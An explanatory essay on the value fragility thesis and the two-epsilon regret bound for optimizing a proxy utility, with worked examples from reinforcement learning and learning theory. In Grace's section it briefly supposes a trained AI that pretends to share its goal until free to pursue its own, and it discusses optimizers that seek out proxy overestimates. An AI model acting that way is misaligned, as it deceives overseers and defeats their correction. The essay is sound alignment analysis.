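# Uniform approximation bounds on utility functions and the value fragility thesis

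## What value fragility says, and what it means to optimize a slightly wrong utility function

Value fragility is the claim that even if two sets of values differ only slightly, a powerful enough agent pursuing one as hard as it can may produce a future that is nearly worthless by the standard of the other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of artificial intelligence, made the best-known case for it in 2009. People who worry about those dangers often rely on the claim because it suggests that a superhuman machine with almost the right goals would be about as bad as one with plainly wrong goals. The claim applies to any agent that can steer the future, human or not.

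A short mathematical argument seems to conflict with value fragility. If an agent maximizes a utility function that is close to the right one in every possible state of the world, it will do almost as well as it could have. Whether the two really conflict depends on what "slightly" means, and making that precise requires a few definitions.

### Utility functions, proxies and regret

A utility function assigns a number to every state of the world, with higher numbers for better states. In discussions of the long-run future, a "state" usually means a whole history of the universe. The true utility u gives each state its actual value by the standard in question, which could be one person's considered values or something broader. A proxy û is the function that an agent optimizes in place of u. It might be a written description of u, a measurement that usually rises and falls with u, or a function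 that a machine has learned from examples.

An agent optimizes a proxy by choosing the state with the highest proxy score from the reachable set, R, which contains every state the agent can bring about. "Strong" or "extreme" optimization mostly means that R is large and the agent searches it thoroughly. Better technology enlarges R, and better planning helps the agent find the high-scoring states in it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that exact utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every physical agent only approximates it.

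Regret measures what the agent loses by using the proxy. If ŝ is the state in R where û is highest, then

regret = (highest value of u in R) − u(ŝ).

Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the proxy's top choice is also the best one available according to u. It is measured in units of u, so a regret of 5 means little unless we know the difference in utility between the best reachable state and a worthless one. If we scale u so that the best reachable future has utility 1 and an empty universe has utility 0, the value fragility thesis is that strongly optimizing a slightly wrong û leads to a regret close to 1.

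An invented example shows how the reachable set matters. A farmer tries fertiliser doses between 0 and 5 kilograms and finds that each kilogram adds about one kilogram of grain, so the farmer uses the proxy û(x) = x for a dose of x kilograms. Suppose the true gain is u(x) = x − x²/100, because heavy doses damage the crop. Over the doses the farmer tried, the proxy is off by at most a quarter of a kilogram.

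| Largest dose possible | Dose with the highest proxy score | True gain at that dose | Best true gain available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 24 | 25 | 1 |
| 80 | 80 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The proxy is the same in every row, but the loss from optimizing it ranges from zero when the reachable set is small to the entire possible gain when the set is large.

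### Goodhart's law and its extremal form

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he observed in writing about British monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." People now use "Goodhart's law" more loosely, to mean that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once somebody optimizes it.

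*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that loose uses of the term "Goodhart's law" conflate. In its model, a regulator cannot observe the true goal, so it admits only states whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and raising the threshold makes the selection stronger.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Very high scores are partly due to luck, so the true value of those states is lower than their scores. This is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is fairly mild. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, where the noise is normally distributed, selecting on the proxy still gives a higher expected true value than not selecting at all.

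The causal variant arises when someone acts on the measure without acting on the goal, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without changing what they know. In the adversarial variant, a second agent with different aims exploits the regulator's choice of measure. The standard example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

Extremal Goodhart bears most directly on value fragility. It occurs when selection pushes the world into states unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal, and the link no longer holds there. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In model insufficiency, the proxy works in the observed range because the terms it omits are small there, but those terms grow large elsewhere. The farmer's straight line has this fault. In a change of regime, the relationship itself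 differs from one region to another. For example, wind speed varies with height differently below and above the atmospheric boundary layer, so a law that is correct at low altitudes fails higher up.

In the regressional variant, mild noise makes an optimizer's results somewhat worse than they look. A future with almost no value requires the link between proxy and true utility to break completely, as it can in the extremal variant.

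### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky published *Value is Fragile* (2009) on the blog Overcoming Bias. Its central claim is that any future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are, roughly, the standards by which people judge and revise their morals.

Yudkowsky begins with the objection that this view may be parochial, since a galaxy of minds quite unlike ours would find great value in their own goals. He replies that he would welcome such a galaxy, with its strange beings and their incomprehensible pleasures, and that this is how the future looks "if things go right". But the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value. If the future does not inherit human values, he thinks it will probably be dull, a universe tiled with paperclips or something equally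 pointless.

The essay then describes minds that have nearly all of human value and lack one part of it.

The first mind lacks boredom, the human desire not to do the same thing endlessly. It finds one superb experience and replays it forever. The second knows which feelings people enjoy but does not care what those feelings are about. It feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. It has turned itself into what philosophers call an experience machine. The third values everything that humans value except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that no one enjoys. Yudkowsky admits that he does not know whether this third mind is possible.

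He concludes from these cases that value is fragile as well as complicated, meaning that human value has more than one dimension whose loss would leave the future worthless. He also says that "not every single blow will shatter all value", a qualification that readers often drop.

Yudkowsky thinks intelligence alone would not lead a mind to see endless repetition as a mistake, because a mind judges its options by the utility function it has. A paperclip maximizer, for example, picks whatever action yields the most paperclips. He also doesn't expect every mind to develop boredom just because boredom is useful. An efficient agent explores only while exploring is useful, then repeats the best option it has found. He thinks the human taste for novelty for its own sake is one particular product of evolution.

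Two things limit how much the essay can establish by itself. First, Yudkowsky says that the defence of its conclusion is spread across about three quarters of his earlier posts. Second, each of its examples leaves something out entirely, which bears on what "slightly" wrong means. The first mind, for instance, does not care about novelty at all. A utility function with one part removed may have a short description in terms of the original ("the same, minus boredom") and still score a great many states very differently.

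Yudkowsky has made a more graded claim elsewhere. Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, quotes him as saying that if one takes an exact thousand-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and begins to mutate it, the value an AI creates by following it "falls off rapidly". This claim covers small alterations as well as deletions, and the three missing-piece examples do not support it.

### Carlsmith's restatement

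The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has done the most to state the thesis in a form that can be assessed. In *Value fragility and AI takeover* (2024), he defines value fragility as the claim that if two agents, A and B, have slightly different values, then by default a future optimized very intensely for A's values will be quite low in value by B's. He first applies this to values "on reflection", meaning the consistent set that a person would endorse after some ideal process of thinking things through. He then offers a version about value systems regardless of who holds them. If û stands for A's values and u for B's, this second version is the claim that maximizing û leaves a large regret.

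Carlsmith separates value fragility from a claim about how people and machines arrive at their values. He calls reflection "extremely non-convergent" if two minds with slightly different psychologies, such as small differences in preferences or ethical convictions, would endorse different values after reflecting. Either claim can be true without the other. Many starting points might lead to the same values, even if any departure from those values would be disastrous. Or reflection might lead people to somewhat different values that all recommend similar futures. The claim about reflection concerns how large the gap between û and u is likely to be, and value fragility concerns how bad a gap of a given size would be.

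Together, the two imply that each person should expect to find almost anyone else's ideal future close to worthless, since people differ at least slightly from one another. Carlsmith doubts this. He guesses that small variations on a single person would often end up with the same values, and says he wouldn't be surprised to find other people's optimal futures pretty great.

He also gives cases where value fragility fails. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist will be fully satisfied by a universe built by a paperclip maximizer, though the reverse does not hold. People who mainly want to prevent suffering have little to fear from a universe of paperclips or rocks, which contains no suffering. The thesis therefore has to be a claim about typical pairs of value systems, or about human values in particular.

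The closest thing to a formal argument for value fragility that Carlsmith has found is extremal Goodhart. Within a restricted range of options, the true utility and the slightly wrong one (the proxy) are correlated. Extreme optimization searches a far larger space, where the correlation breaks down. There, knowing that a state has the highest possible proxy score gives you no information about its true utility, so you should expect it to be worth as much as a randomly chosen state is on average. For most human values, a random arrangement of matter is worth approximately nothing. Carlsmith does not regard the argument as airtight, since it needs an account of when and why the correlation breaks down, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on that step.

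Carlsmith also has a worry about the usual examples. Paperclips are so far from human values that even an AI that optimizes only weakly for them produces little that people want. A fairer test would be an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly wrong concept of each. Carlsmith says it is much less clear how hard such an AI would have to optimize before its behaviour diverged from actual helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

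### Grace's doubt

Grace also argues that Yudkowsky's examples show that value does not survive "having components of it moved to zero", which is an odd thing to call fragility and implies little about smaller errors. She compares value to a human face, which no longer looks like a face without its nose. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but a machine-learning system trained on photographs rarely does. Similarly, a person trying to write down human values might leave out boredom. If machines instead learn values from many examples, the errors to worry about will be of another kind, and perhaps small enough that little value is lost.

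A toy example shows the difference between omitting a value and underweighting it. Suppose that the worth of a future is the product of three quantities (novelty, contact with reality and conscious experience) and that an agent divides a fixed stock of resources among them. The best division is a third each. If the agent's proxy omits novelty, the agent spends nothing on it, and the product is zero. If the proxy includes all three but gives novelty an exponent of 0.9 instead of 1, the agent spends 31 percent of its resources on novelty instead of 33 percent and loses about 0.4 percent of the achievable value. Even with an exponent of 0.5, the loss is only about 14 percent.

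Grace treats whether learned values will be close enough as an open, quantitative question. Human values already occupy a region, since people differ, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how a period of reflection went. Leaving the future to an AI whose values fell within this region would be no worse, in expectation, than leaving it to some other human. She sees two things that could push a trained system's values outside that region. A finite set of examples never fixes the target exactly, and training might produce a system that pretends to share the goal until it is free to pursue its own.

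The comparison with faces is also imperfect, because a face generator produces images that resemble its training photographs and doesn't search all possible images for the one that scores highest as a face. Value fragility is about an agent that does search for the highest score. The toy calculation similarly makes the problem easier by assuming that the proxy has the right form in every state and errs only in one weight.

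So "slightly different" could mean a small edit to a description, a small change in how much one good counts against another, close agreement on familiar cases, or a small difference in score at every state. Only the last is the theorem's condition, and the farmer's proxy met it for doses up to 5 kilograms but failed it badly at 100. Whether a slightly wrong utility function is dangerous to optimize depends on the sense in which it is close to the right one, and on the states where it is close.

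## The two-epsilon bound: proof, variants and limits

If a proxy is within ε of true utility at every reachable state, an agent that picks the state with the highest proxy score loses at most 2ε of true utility. The proof takes one line of algebra and does not depend on the size of the reachable set. Giving the agent more power and more options therefore cannot push the loss above 2ε, as long as the proxy is also within ε of true utility for every added option.

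### The theorem and its proof

Write s* for the state in R with the highest true utility; ŝ is still the proxy's top choice. The theorem assumes that

|û(s) − u(s)| ≤ ε for every state s in R,

which means that the uniform error, sup |û − u|, is at most ε. It concludes that

u(s*) − u(ŝ) ≤ 2ε.

To prove this, add and subtract the proxy scores of both states, which splits the regret into three terms:

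u(s*) − u(ŝ) = [u(s*) − û(s*)] + [û(s*) − û(ŝ)] + [û(ŝ) − u(ŝ)].

The first term is the amount by which the proxy underestimates the best state, which is at most ε. The second is the best state's proxy score minus that of ŝ, which cannot be positive because no state in R has a higher proxy score than ŝ. The third is the amount by which the proxy overestimates ŝ, which is also at most ε. The sum is therefore at most 2ε.

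The farmer's fertiliser example illustrates the three terms. When doses can go up to 100 kilograms, the best dose is 50, but the proxy is highest at 100. The true gain at 50 kilograms is 25 and the proxy score is 50, so the first term is −25. The second is 50 − 100 = −50, and the third is 100 − 0 = 100. Their sum, 25, is the regret. The uniform error over this range is 100, so the theorem only guarantees a loss below 200, even though no dose in the range could lose the farmer more than 25. The bound can therefore be far above the actual loss, and a large uniform error does not by itself show that optimizing the proxy will cause a large loss.

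The theorem is more informative when used to infer error from regret. On a scale where an empty universe scores 0 and the best reachable future scores 1, suppose optimizing a proxy leads to a regret close to 1. The proxy's underestimate of the best future and its overestimate of the chosen one must then add up to nearly 1 or more, so at least one of them must be about a half or larger. Any utility function that leads its optimizer to a worthless future is therefore badly wrong about at least one future. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom is an example, since it gives its top score to an endless replay that a human would score near zero. Defenders of value fragility therefore need a definition of "slightly different" that allows errors this large.

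### When the loss reaches the bound

The factor of two is necessary. Suppose state A has true utility 0.80, state B has 0.70, and the proxy scores both at 0.75. The proxy is off by 0.05 at each state, so ε = 0.05. The two states tie under the proxy, so the agent may pick B and lose 0.10, which is 2ε.

The agent can lose almost as much without a tie, when the proxy scores the worse state higher. If B's true utility is 0.702 and the proxy scores are 0.750 for A and 0.751 for B, both errors are still within 0.05, but the agent now definitely picks B and loses 0.098.

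For this to happen, the two errors must have opposite signs. If a proxy overestimates both states by 0.05, the gap between them doesn't change and the agent chooses correctly. The states must also be close in true utility. If the best state beats every other by more than 2ε, the agent is certain to choose it, and the loss is zero. This guarantee is more useful when there are few options. A reachable set that contains every possible arrangement of a galaxy will usually have many states just below the best one, so the agent will probably choose one of those instead, losing at most 2ε.

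### Imperfect optimizers, fewer options and uncertain outcomes

Real agents do not find the exact maximum. If the agent picks a state whose proxy score is within δ of the highest available, the second term in the proof can be as large as δ instead of zero, and the loss is at most 2ε + δ. In the example of states A and B, suppose B's true utility is lowered to 0.68 and its proxy score to 0.73. An agent that tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 might now pick B and lose 0.12, which is 2 × 0.05 + 0.02. This bound also covers infinite sets of options in which the proxy scores approach a limit that no option reaches.

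The proof also doesn't require R to contain everything the agent could do. R can be a shortlist, the options within a budget or the set of legally permitted actions, and the proxy then only needs to be accurate on those. The 2ε is measured from the best option in R, so if R leaves out every good option, the agent's choice will be bad even though it is within 2ε of the best one available.

An agent usually chooses an action without knowing for sure which state will follow. Suppose it chooses the action with the highest expected proxy utility. Each action's expected proxy utility is within ε of its expected true utility, because a probability-weighted average of errors that are each at most ε is itself at most ε. The theorem therefore applies with actions as the options, and the agent loses at most 2ε in expected true utility.

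This step uses the same probabilities on both sides, so the bound does not cover losses from wrong beliefs. Suppose a treatment is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, while leaving things alone is worth a certain 0.8. An agent that believes the treatment works nine times in ten will choose it. If the treatment really works one time in ten, the agent's expected utility is 0.1, which is 0.7 less than leaving things alone, even though its utility function is exactly right (ε = 0).

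### Decisions in sequence

So far the agent has made a single choice, which is enough when a "state" is a whole history of the universe. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards how to act, breaks the problem into steps. At each step the agent is in some situation, also called a "state", takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1.

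Suppose the agent optimizes a proxy reward that is within ε of the true reward for every state and action. Any policy's proxy return then differs from its true return by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). Applying the theorem with policies as the options gives a loss of at most 2ε/(1−γ).

As γ approaches 1, the bound and the maximum return grow at the same rate. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 1/(1−γ), so the agent loses at most a fraction 2ε of it, whatever the discount factor. Without discounting, the loss over T steps is at most 2εT out of a possible T, which is the same fraction.

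The course notes *Model approximation* (2024) give the same figure as a special case of a theorem that also covers wrong beliefs about what follows from each action. For each state and action, the absolute differences between the true and assumed probabilities of each next state are added up, and d is the largest of these sums. When the proxy rewards lie between 0 and 1, wrong beliefs add γd/(1−γ)² to the bound. At γ = 0.99, an agent that puts half a percentage point of probability on the wrong next state has d = 0.01, and the extra term is 99, while the maximum return is 100. The guarantee is much more sensitive to errors about how the world works than to errors about rewards.

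Small errors can also occur in a value function V, which estimates the best return achievable from each state. Many agents store such a function and act greedily, choosing the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that if V is within ε of the correct value at every state, the greedy policy loses at most 2γε/(1−γ). They tightened a 1987 result by Bertsekas and wanted to know whether small approximation errors could lead to arbitrarily bad performance.

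The proof starts from the state where the greedy policy has its largest loss, L. The greedy action there has an estimated value at least as high as the optimal action's, and each estimate is off by at most γε, so this one choice loses at most 2γε. From the next state on, the agent loses at most L more, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

The formula resembles the one for reward errors, but ε is now an error in the total return, and it can cause a new loss at every step. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and compares a reward error of 0.01 per step with a value error of 1 percent of the maximum return.

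| Discount factor γ | Maximum return | Bound on loss from the reward error | Bound on loss from the value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.2 (2%) | 1.8 (18%) |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 (2%) | 198 (198%) |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 19,980 (1,998%) |

The loss cannot exceed the maximum return, so the last two entries in the right-hand column guarantee nothing. At γ = 0.99, the bound rules out a total loss only if the value function is accurate to within about half a percent of the maximum return.

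A small example shows that the greedy bound can be exact. An agent can take a prize of 0.9 now, which ends the game, or wait a step and face the same choice again. With γ = 0.9, the best choice is to take the prize at once. Suppose the value function is off by ε = 0.05 in each state, so that it assigns 0.95 instead of 0.90 to still being in the game, and −0.05 instead of 0 to the game being over. Taking the prize then appears to be worth 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.855, and waiting appears to be worth the same amount, 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. If the agent breaks the tie by waiting, it will wait forever and get nothing. It loses the full 0.9, which equals the bound 2γε/(1−γ).

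Singh and Yee extend the result in two ways. If the agent also has the rewards wrong by up to α, the bound becomes (2γε + 2α)/(1−γ). If the agent stores a value for each action in each state, as in Q-learning, the bound is 2ε/(1−γ). In the lecture notes *Large State Space*, Mansour (2000) adds that when there are finitely many policies, a small enough error makes the greedy policy exactly optimal, which is the same point made earlier about clear margins.

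Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can fail completely and still have a small loss. Suppose the agent's only task is to reach a goal worth 1 that is fifty steps away, and γ is 0.9. At the start, reaching the goal is worth 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so a policy that never goes there loses only that much. The theorem limits the loss in whatever units the designer chose, so it is up to the designer to choose units in which the failures that matter produce large losses.

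Computing ε directly requires the optimal value function, which the agent lacks. The 1994 paper shows how an agent that knows the rewards and the transition probabilities can still bound ε. The agent updates its value estimates once, and the largest change, divided by 1−γ, is an upper limit on ε. No such check exists for the gap between a proxy and the true utility. Updating a value function tests it against the rewards it is supposed to summarise, so if those rewards are wrong, the estimates can converge fully and still be wrong.

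### Which errors can hurt

The proof used the proxy's accuracy at only two states, and in only one direction at each. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* (Langlois, Alignment Forum, 11 July 2018) therefore replaces the accuracy assumption with a weaker one. If the proxy underestimates the best state by at most a and overestimates the chosen state by at most b, the regret is at most a + b, whatever the proxy's other errors.

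Three options illustrate how much weaker this is.

| Option | True utility | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.60 | −5.00 |

The proxy is wrong about C by 5.6, so the two-epsilon bound is 11.2, which is uninformative for utilities between 0 and 1. But C is neither the best option nor the one the agent picks. The proxy underestimates A by 0.10 and B, the option the agent picks, by 0.02, so b is −0.02 and the one-sided bound is 0.08. The actual loss is 0.05.

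*Bounding Goodhart's Law* states the result for policies, using the average error over the states that a policy visits. The regret is at most 3ε if the proxy underestimates reward by at most ε on average over the best policy's states, overestimates it by at most ε on average over the chosen policy's states, and gives the chosen policy a return at most ε below that of the best policy. Gleave and colleagues (2020) use a similar step in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They define a distance between two reward functions and use the average error along the paths of the two optimal policies to show that this distance limits the regret of optimizing one function in place of the other.

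Langlois concludes that, where information is lacking, a proxy should err towards scores that are too low. Lowering every score by the same amount changes no choice and improves no bound, since a rises by exactly as much as b falls. The designer must instead lower the scores of doubtful states without lowering those of the states the best policy reaches, but a designer who knew which states it reaches would have little need for a proxy.

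This problem is partly avoidable because the comparison policy does not have to be optimal. If a human's usual behaviour replaces s*, the same algebra shows that the agent does at most a + b worse than the human, where a is now the underestimate on states the human visits. People can check those states. Langlois builds a rough training procedure on this idea and describes it as very flawed.

The overestimate at the chosen state is harder to control because the agent picks that state for its high score, which favours states whose scores are too high. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky helped to found, names this effect and explains that a powerful agent optimizing a proxy will implicitly seek out the places where the proxy exceeds the true value. Uniform accuracy does not stop this search, but it guarantees that no overestimate the agent finds exceeds ε.

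### The same step in learning theory

Statistical learning theory, which studies how well a predictor fitted to a sample will do on new cases, has used the same argument for decades. A predictor's true risk is its average loss over all possible cases, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the sample. The goal is low true risk, but the learner can measure only empirical risk, so it picks the predictor with the lowest empirical risk. Empirical risk is the proxy here, with the sign reversed because the learner minimizes it.

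Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, split the excess risk of the chosen predictor into the same three terms and note that the middle one cannot be positive. The lecture slides *Learning via Uniform Convergence* include the result as a textbook lemma. If every predictor's empirical risk is within ε/2 of its true risk, the chosen predictor's true risk is within ε of the best predictor's. A proof in *Calibrating conditional risk* (2026) uses the same sum to bound excess risk by twice the uniform deviation, the largest gap between true and empirical risk across the class.

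Bartlett and colleagues also explain why one of the two remaining terms is harder to bound than the other. The best predictor does not depend on the sample, so its empirical risk approaches its true risk as the sample grows, by the ordinary law of large numbers. That law does not apply directly to the chosen predictor, which does depend on the sample. It was chosen partly because it happened to do well on that sample, so its empirical risk is a biased estimate of its true risk, just as the utility at ŝ was overestimated. They therefore bound the error for every predictor in the class at once. They call this approach crude, but add that in many situations it cannot be improved by more than a constant factor without stronger assumptions.

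Learning theorists can use the bound because they can establish its premise. When the cases in the sample are independent draws from one distribution, and the class of predictors is not too rich, they can prove that the uniform deviation is probably small. The deviation is uniform over predictors, but each predictor's risk is an average over cases, so a predictor with a very low risk can still be completely wrong about a case that hardly ever comes up. The theorem about utility functions requires accuracy at each state, including states that no sample is likely to contain, and a small uniform deviation does not guarantee this.

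### The bound in the fragility debate

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, brought the bound into the debate when he reviewed an earlier post by Grace, *But exactly how complex and fragile*. Turner thought people were arguing about an underspecified question. He wrote that fragility is a measure of sensitivity, and that it depends on both how the values are changed and what kind of system acts on them. The 2ε bound settles the case where the change is uniformly small and the system is a perfect maximizer. Turner gave the bound in its per-step form and pointed readers to the Arbital entry on Goodhart's curse. John Wentworth later raised the same bound with Carlsmith as a reason to look for the trouble in states where the proxy is a poor approximation.

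Turner's framing seems right, and it explains why proofs that human value is fragile do not contradict the theorem. For example, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that disastrous proxies can pass a strict accuracy test, but that test allows large errors on rare states, which the theorem's premise rules out.

In reply to Langlois's post, Abram Demski thought uniform accuracy very unrealistic in many cases, since one should expect a few states in which something fools the proxy entirely. Another commenter, who co-wrote the Goodhart taxonomy, added that the bound assumes a correct model of the system and no adversary, and so covers only the regressional variant, where the proxy is the goal plus noise. The point about the model is correct, as the treatment example showed. Whether the point about adversaries holds depends on what the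 proxy measures. If û is a fixed function of the whole state and is within ε of u even in the states that an opponent can bring about, then the opponent can do at most 2ε of harm through the proxy's errors. A bounty on dead cobras does not meet this condition, because it counts dead snakes and so gives the same score to a city that has killed its wild cobras and a city full of cobra farms.

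## Which small differences in values are uniformly small

Applying the two-epsilon bound requires a value for ε, which depends on the arbitrary units of utility. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant or adding a constant to it, called a positive affine transformation, leaves every preference it represents unchanged, including preferences between gambles. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. They have different zeros and units, but the warmer of two days has the higher reading on both scales.

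If we multiply both u and û by a thousand, ε also becomes a thousand times larger. So we can't tell whether an ε of 0.01 is small, any more than a regret of 0.01, until we compare it with the differences in true utility between states.

The proxy's scale also matters. If u runs from 0 to 1 and û = 2u, the uniform error is 1, as large as the whole range of u, yet an agent optimizing û always chooses correctly. We can avoid this problem by rescaling the proxy before measuring its error. An agent makes the same choices with aû + b as with û, for any positive a and any b, so the bound holds for every such version and we can use the one with the smallest ε. We can then define the relative error as that ε divided by the gap between the highest and lowest true utility in the reachable set.

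The relative error is never more than a half. If we make the scaling factor a very small, we can turn any bounded proxy into a nearly constant function at the midpoint of u's range, and no state's utility is further than half the range from that midpoint. When the relative error is a half, the bound on regret equals the whole range, so it rules out no possible loss. We can still infer error from regret, because a loss of some fraction of the range means a relative error of at least half that fraction, however we rescale the proxy.

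When the agent knows exactly which state each action leads to, more rescalings are harmless. Suppose true utility u runs from 0 to 10 and the proxy is û = u³. The proxy is off by 990 at the top, but cubing keeps the order of the states, so the agent still picks the best one. Under uncertainty, the agent may choose worse options. If it canSelect a certain 5 or a one-in-five chance of 10 (and otherwise 0), the certain option scores 125 under the proxy and the gamble scores 200, so the agent gambles and gives up 3 in expected true utility.

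### Which range to compare with

Relative error depends on which states set the range. Suppose that everyday outcomes have true utilities between 0 and 1, an empty universe has 0, and the best future a spacefaring civilisation could reach has 1,000,000. A proxy with a uniform error of 10 is very accurate relative to that full range, and an agent that uses it to choose among all these futures loses at most 20 out of a million. But 10 is larger than any difference among everyday outcomes, so the proxy could rank them in reverse order. If the agent can only bring about everyday outcomes, it can't lose more than 1 whatever it chooses, so the bound of 20 is useless.

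A proxy utility function might be within 0.01 of the true one on every everyday outcome and still give a worthless galaxy a score of 1,000,000. A small error on everyday outcomes doesn't limit the error elsewhere, so the claim that a machine's values are "99 percent right" is unclear unless we know what the percentage is of.

If the worst reachable future contains enormous suffering and has a true utility of −100 million, then one percent of the full range is about a million. That is roughly the entire difference between the best future and an empty one, so a proxy with a relative error of one percent could lead to an empty universe. Dividing ε by the gap between the best future and a worthless one is therefore better for questions about value fragility.

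Cross and colleagues deal with the scale problem by stipulating a scale. In their model with finitely many states, both value functions share a calibrated scale on which 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best. In their continuous model, every value function must reach 0 in some state and 1 in another, which picks out one representative from each family of equivalent functions. The size of an error then has a definite meaning, but only relative to the states in the model.

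### Small edits to a description

A tiny change in the description of a reward function can produce the largest possible uniform error. Suppose states are points on a line and the true reward is 1 at s = 1 and 0 everywhere else. *Bounding Goodhart's Law* considers a proxy that puts the reward at s = 0.999 instead. The descriptions differ by one part in a thousand, and the functions disagree at only two points. But the error at each of those points is 1, the full range of the reward, and an agent that optimizes the proxy goes to 0.999 and earns a true reward of 0.

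The post compares this with a second proxy, which gives 0.999 at s = 1, 0.001 at s = 0.999 and −10 at s = 2. The agent goes to s = 1 and loses nothing, even though this proxy looks like a much worse description and has a uniform error of 10. Langlois concludes that it is bad to assign high value to the wrong things but fairly harmless to assign a somewhat wrong value to the right ones.

Moving the reward by a thousandth was disastrous because the true reward drops abruptly from 1 to 0. Suppose instead that it falls linearly on either side of s = 1 and reaches zero at a distance w. If the proxy has the same shape but peaks at 0.999, the uniform error and the regret are both 0.001/w, capped at 1.

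| Distance w over which value falls to zero | Uniform error of the shifted proxy | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 |

Whether a small shift in the target is a small change in values therefore depends on how steeply value falls off around the target. Yudkowsky's missing-dimension examples suggest that it falls very steeply in some directions, but they don't show how steeply it falls when one good is only slightly misdescribed.

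The research note *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the more extreme case of putting a minus sign in front of the whole utility function. This roughly one-bit change to the specification makes the agent seek the worst state it can reach. The agent loses the whole range, so the relative error is a half, the largest possible. According to the note, small changes usually have small effects. If values resemble a convex loss function, a small change in its parameters moves the optimum only a little.

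That reassurance holds only if the loss has some curvature. A straight line is also convex, but a tiny change in its slope, from just above zero to just below, moves its optimum over an interval from one end to the other. How much this matters depends on the length of the interval.

### When the reachable set grows

Suppose an agent produces a main good m, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and a side effect c. The side effect is slightly harmful, but the proxy treats it as slightly beneficial:

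u = m − 0.01c and û = m + 0.01c.

The two formulas differ by 0.02 in one weight, so the proxy's error at any state is 0.02c. If the agent can set m and c independently, it always chooses m = 1 and makes c as large as it can. True utility is highest at m = 1 and c = 0, where it equals 1.

| Largest possible c | Uniform error | Two-epsilon bound | True utility of the agent's choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
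| 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | −9,999 | 10,000 |

When c stays between 0 and 1, the proxy is uniformly close to the true utility, and the agent loses one percent of the value of the main good. When c can reach 100, the agent's choice is worth no more than doing nothing. When c can reach a million, the agent loses ten thousand times the value of the main good. Neither formula changes from row to row, so we cannot determine from the formulas alone whether the proxy is safe to optimize.

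Rescaling doesn't fix the proxy. Subtracting 0.01 times the largest possible c from every proxy score centers the errors on zero and halves the uniform error, to 0.01 in the first row and 10,000 in the last. The bound is then only twice the actual loss in both rows.

But a larger reachable set is not always more dangerous. Suppose m can also reach a million. The best state is then worth 1,000,000 and the agent's choice 990,000, a loss of one percent, as in the smallest case. Greater power is a problem when it lets the agent increase the misjudged side effect faster than the good that the proxy judges correctly. So anyone who argues that advanced technology makes small errors in values fatal has to explain why misjudged quantities would grow faster than correctly judged ones.

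### Leaving an attribute out

The most studied kind of wrong utility function leaves out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. Limited resources make it impossible to maximize them all, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. A machine receives a proxy utility function that increases with some of the attributes and doesn't depend on the others.

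Their first theorem is that if the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible level in that state. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and raise the proxy score. This holds for any continuous proxy that strictly increases with each attribute it includes.

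A proxy that omits some attributes can be uniformly close to the true utility only if those attributes have little effect on it. Two states that match on every included attribute get the same proxy score. If their true utilities differ by D, the proxy must be wrong by at least D/2 for one of them. So the uniform error bound ε is at least half of the largest change in true utility that the omitted attributes can produce while the included ones stay fixed.

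Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of an online content recommender shows how large this can be. Its true utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

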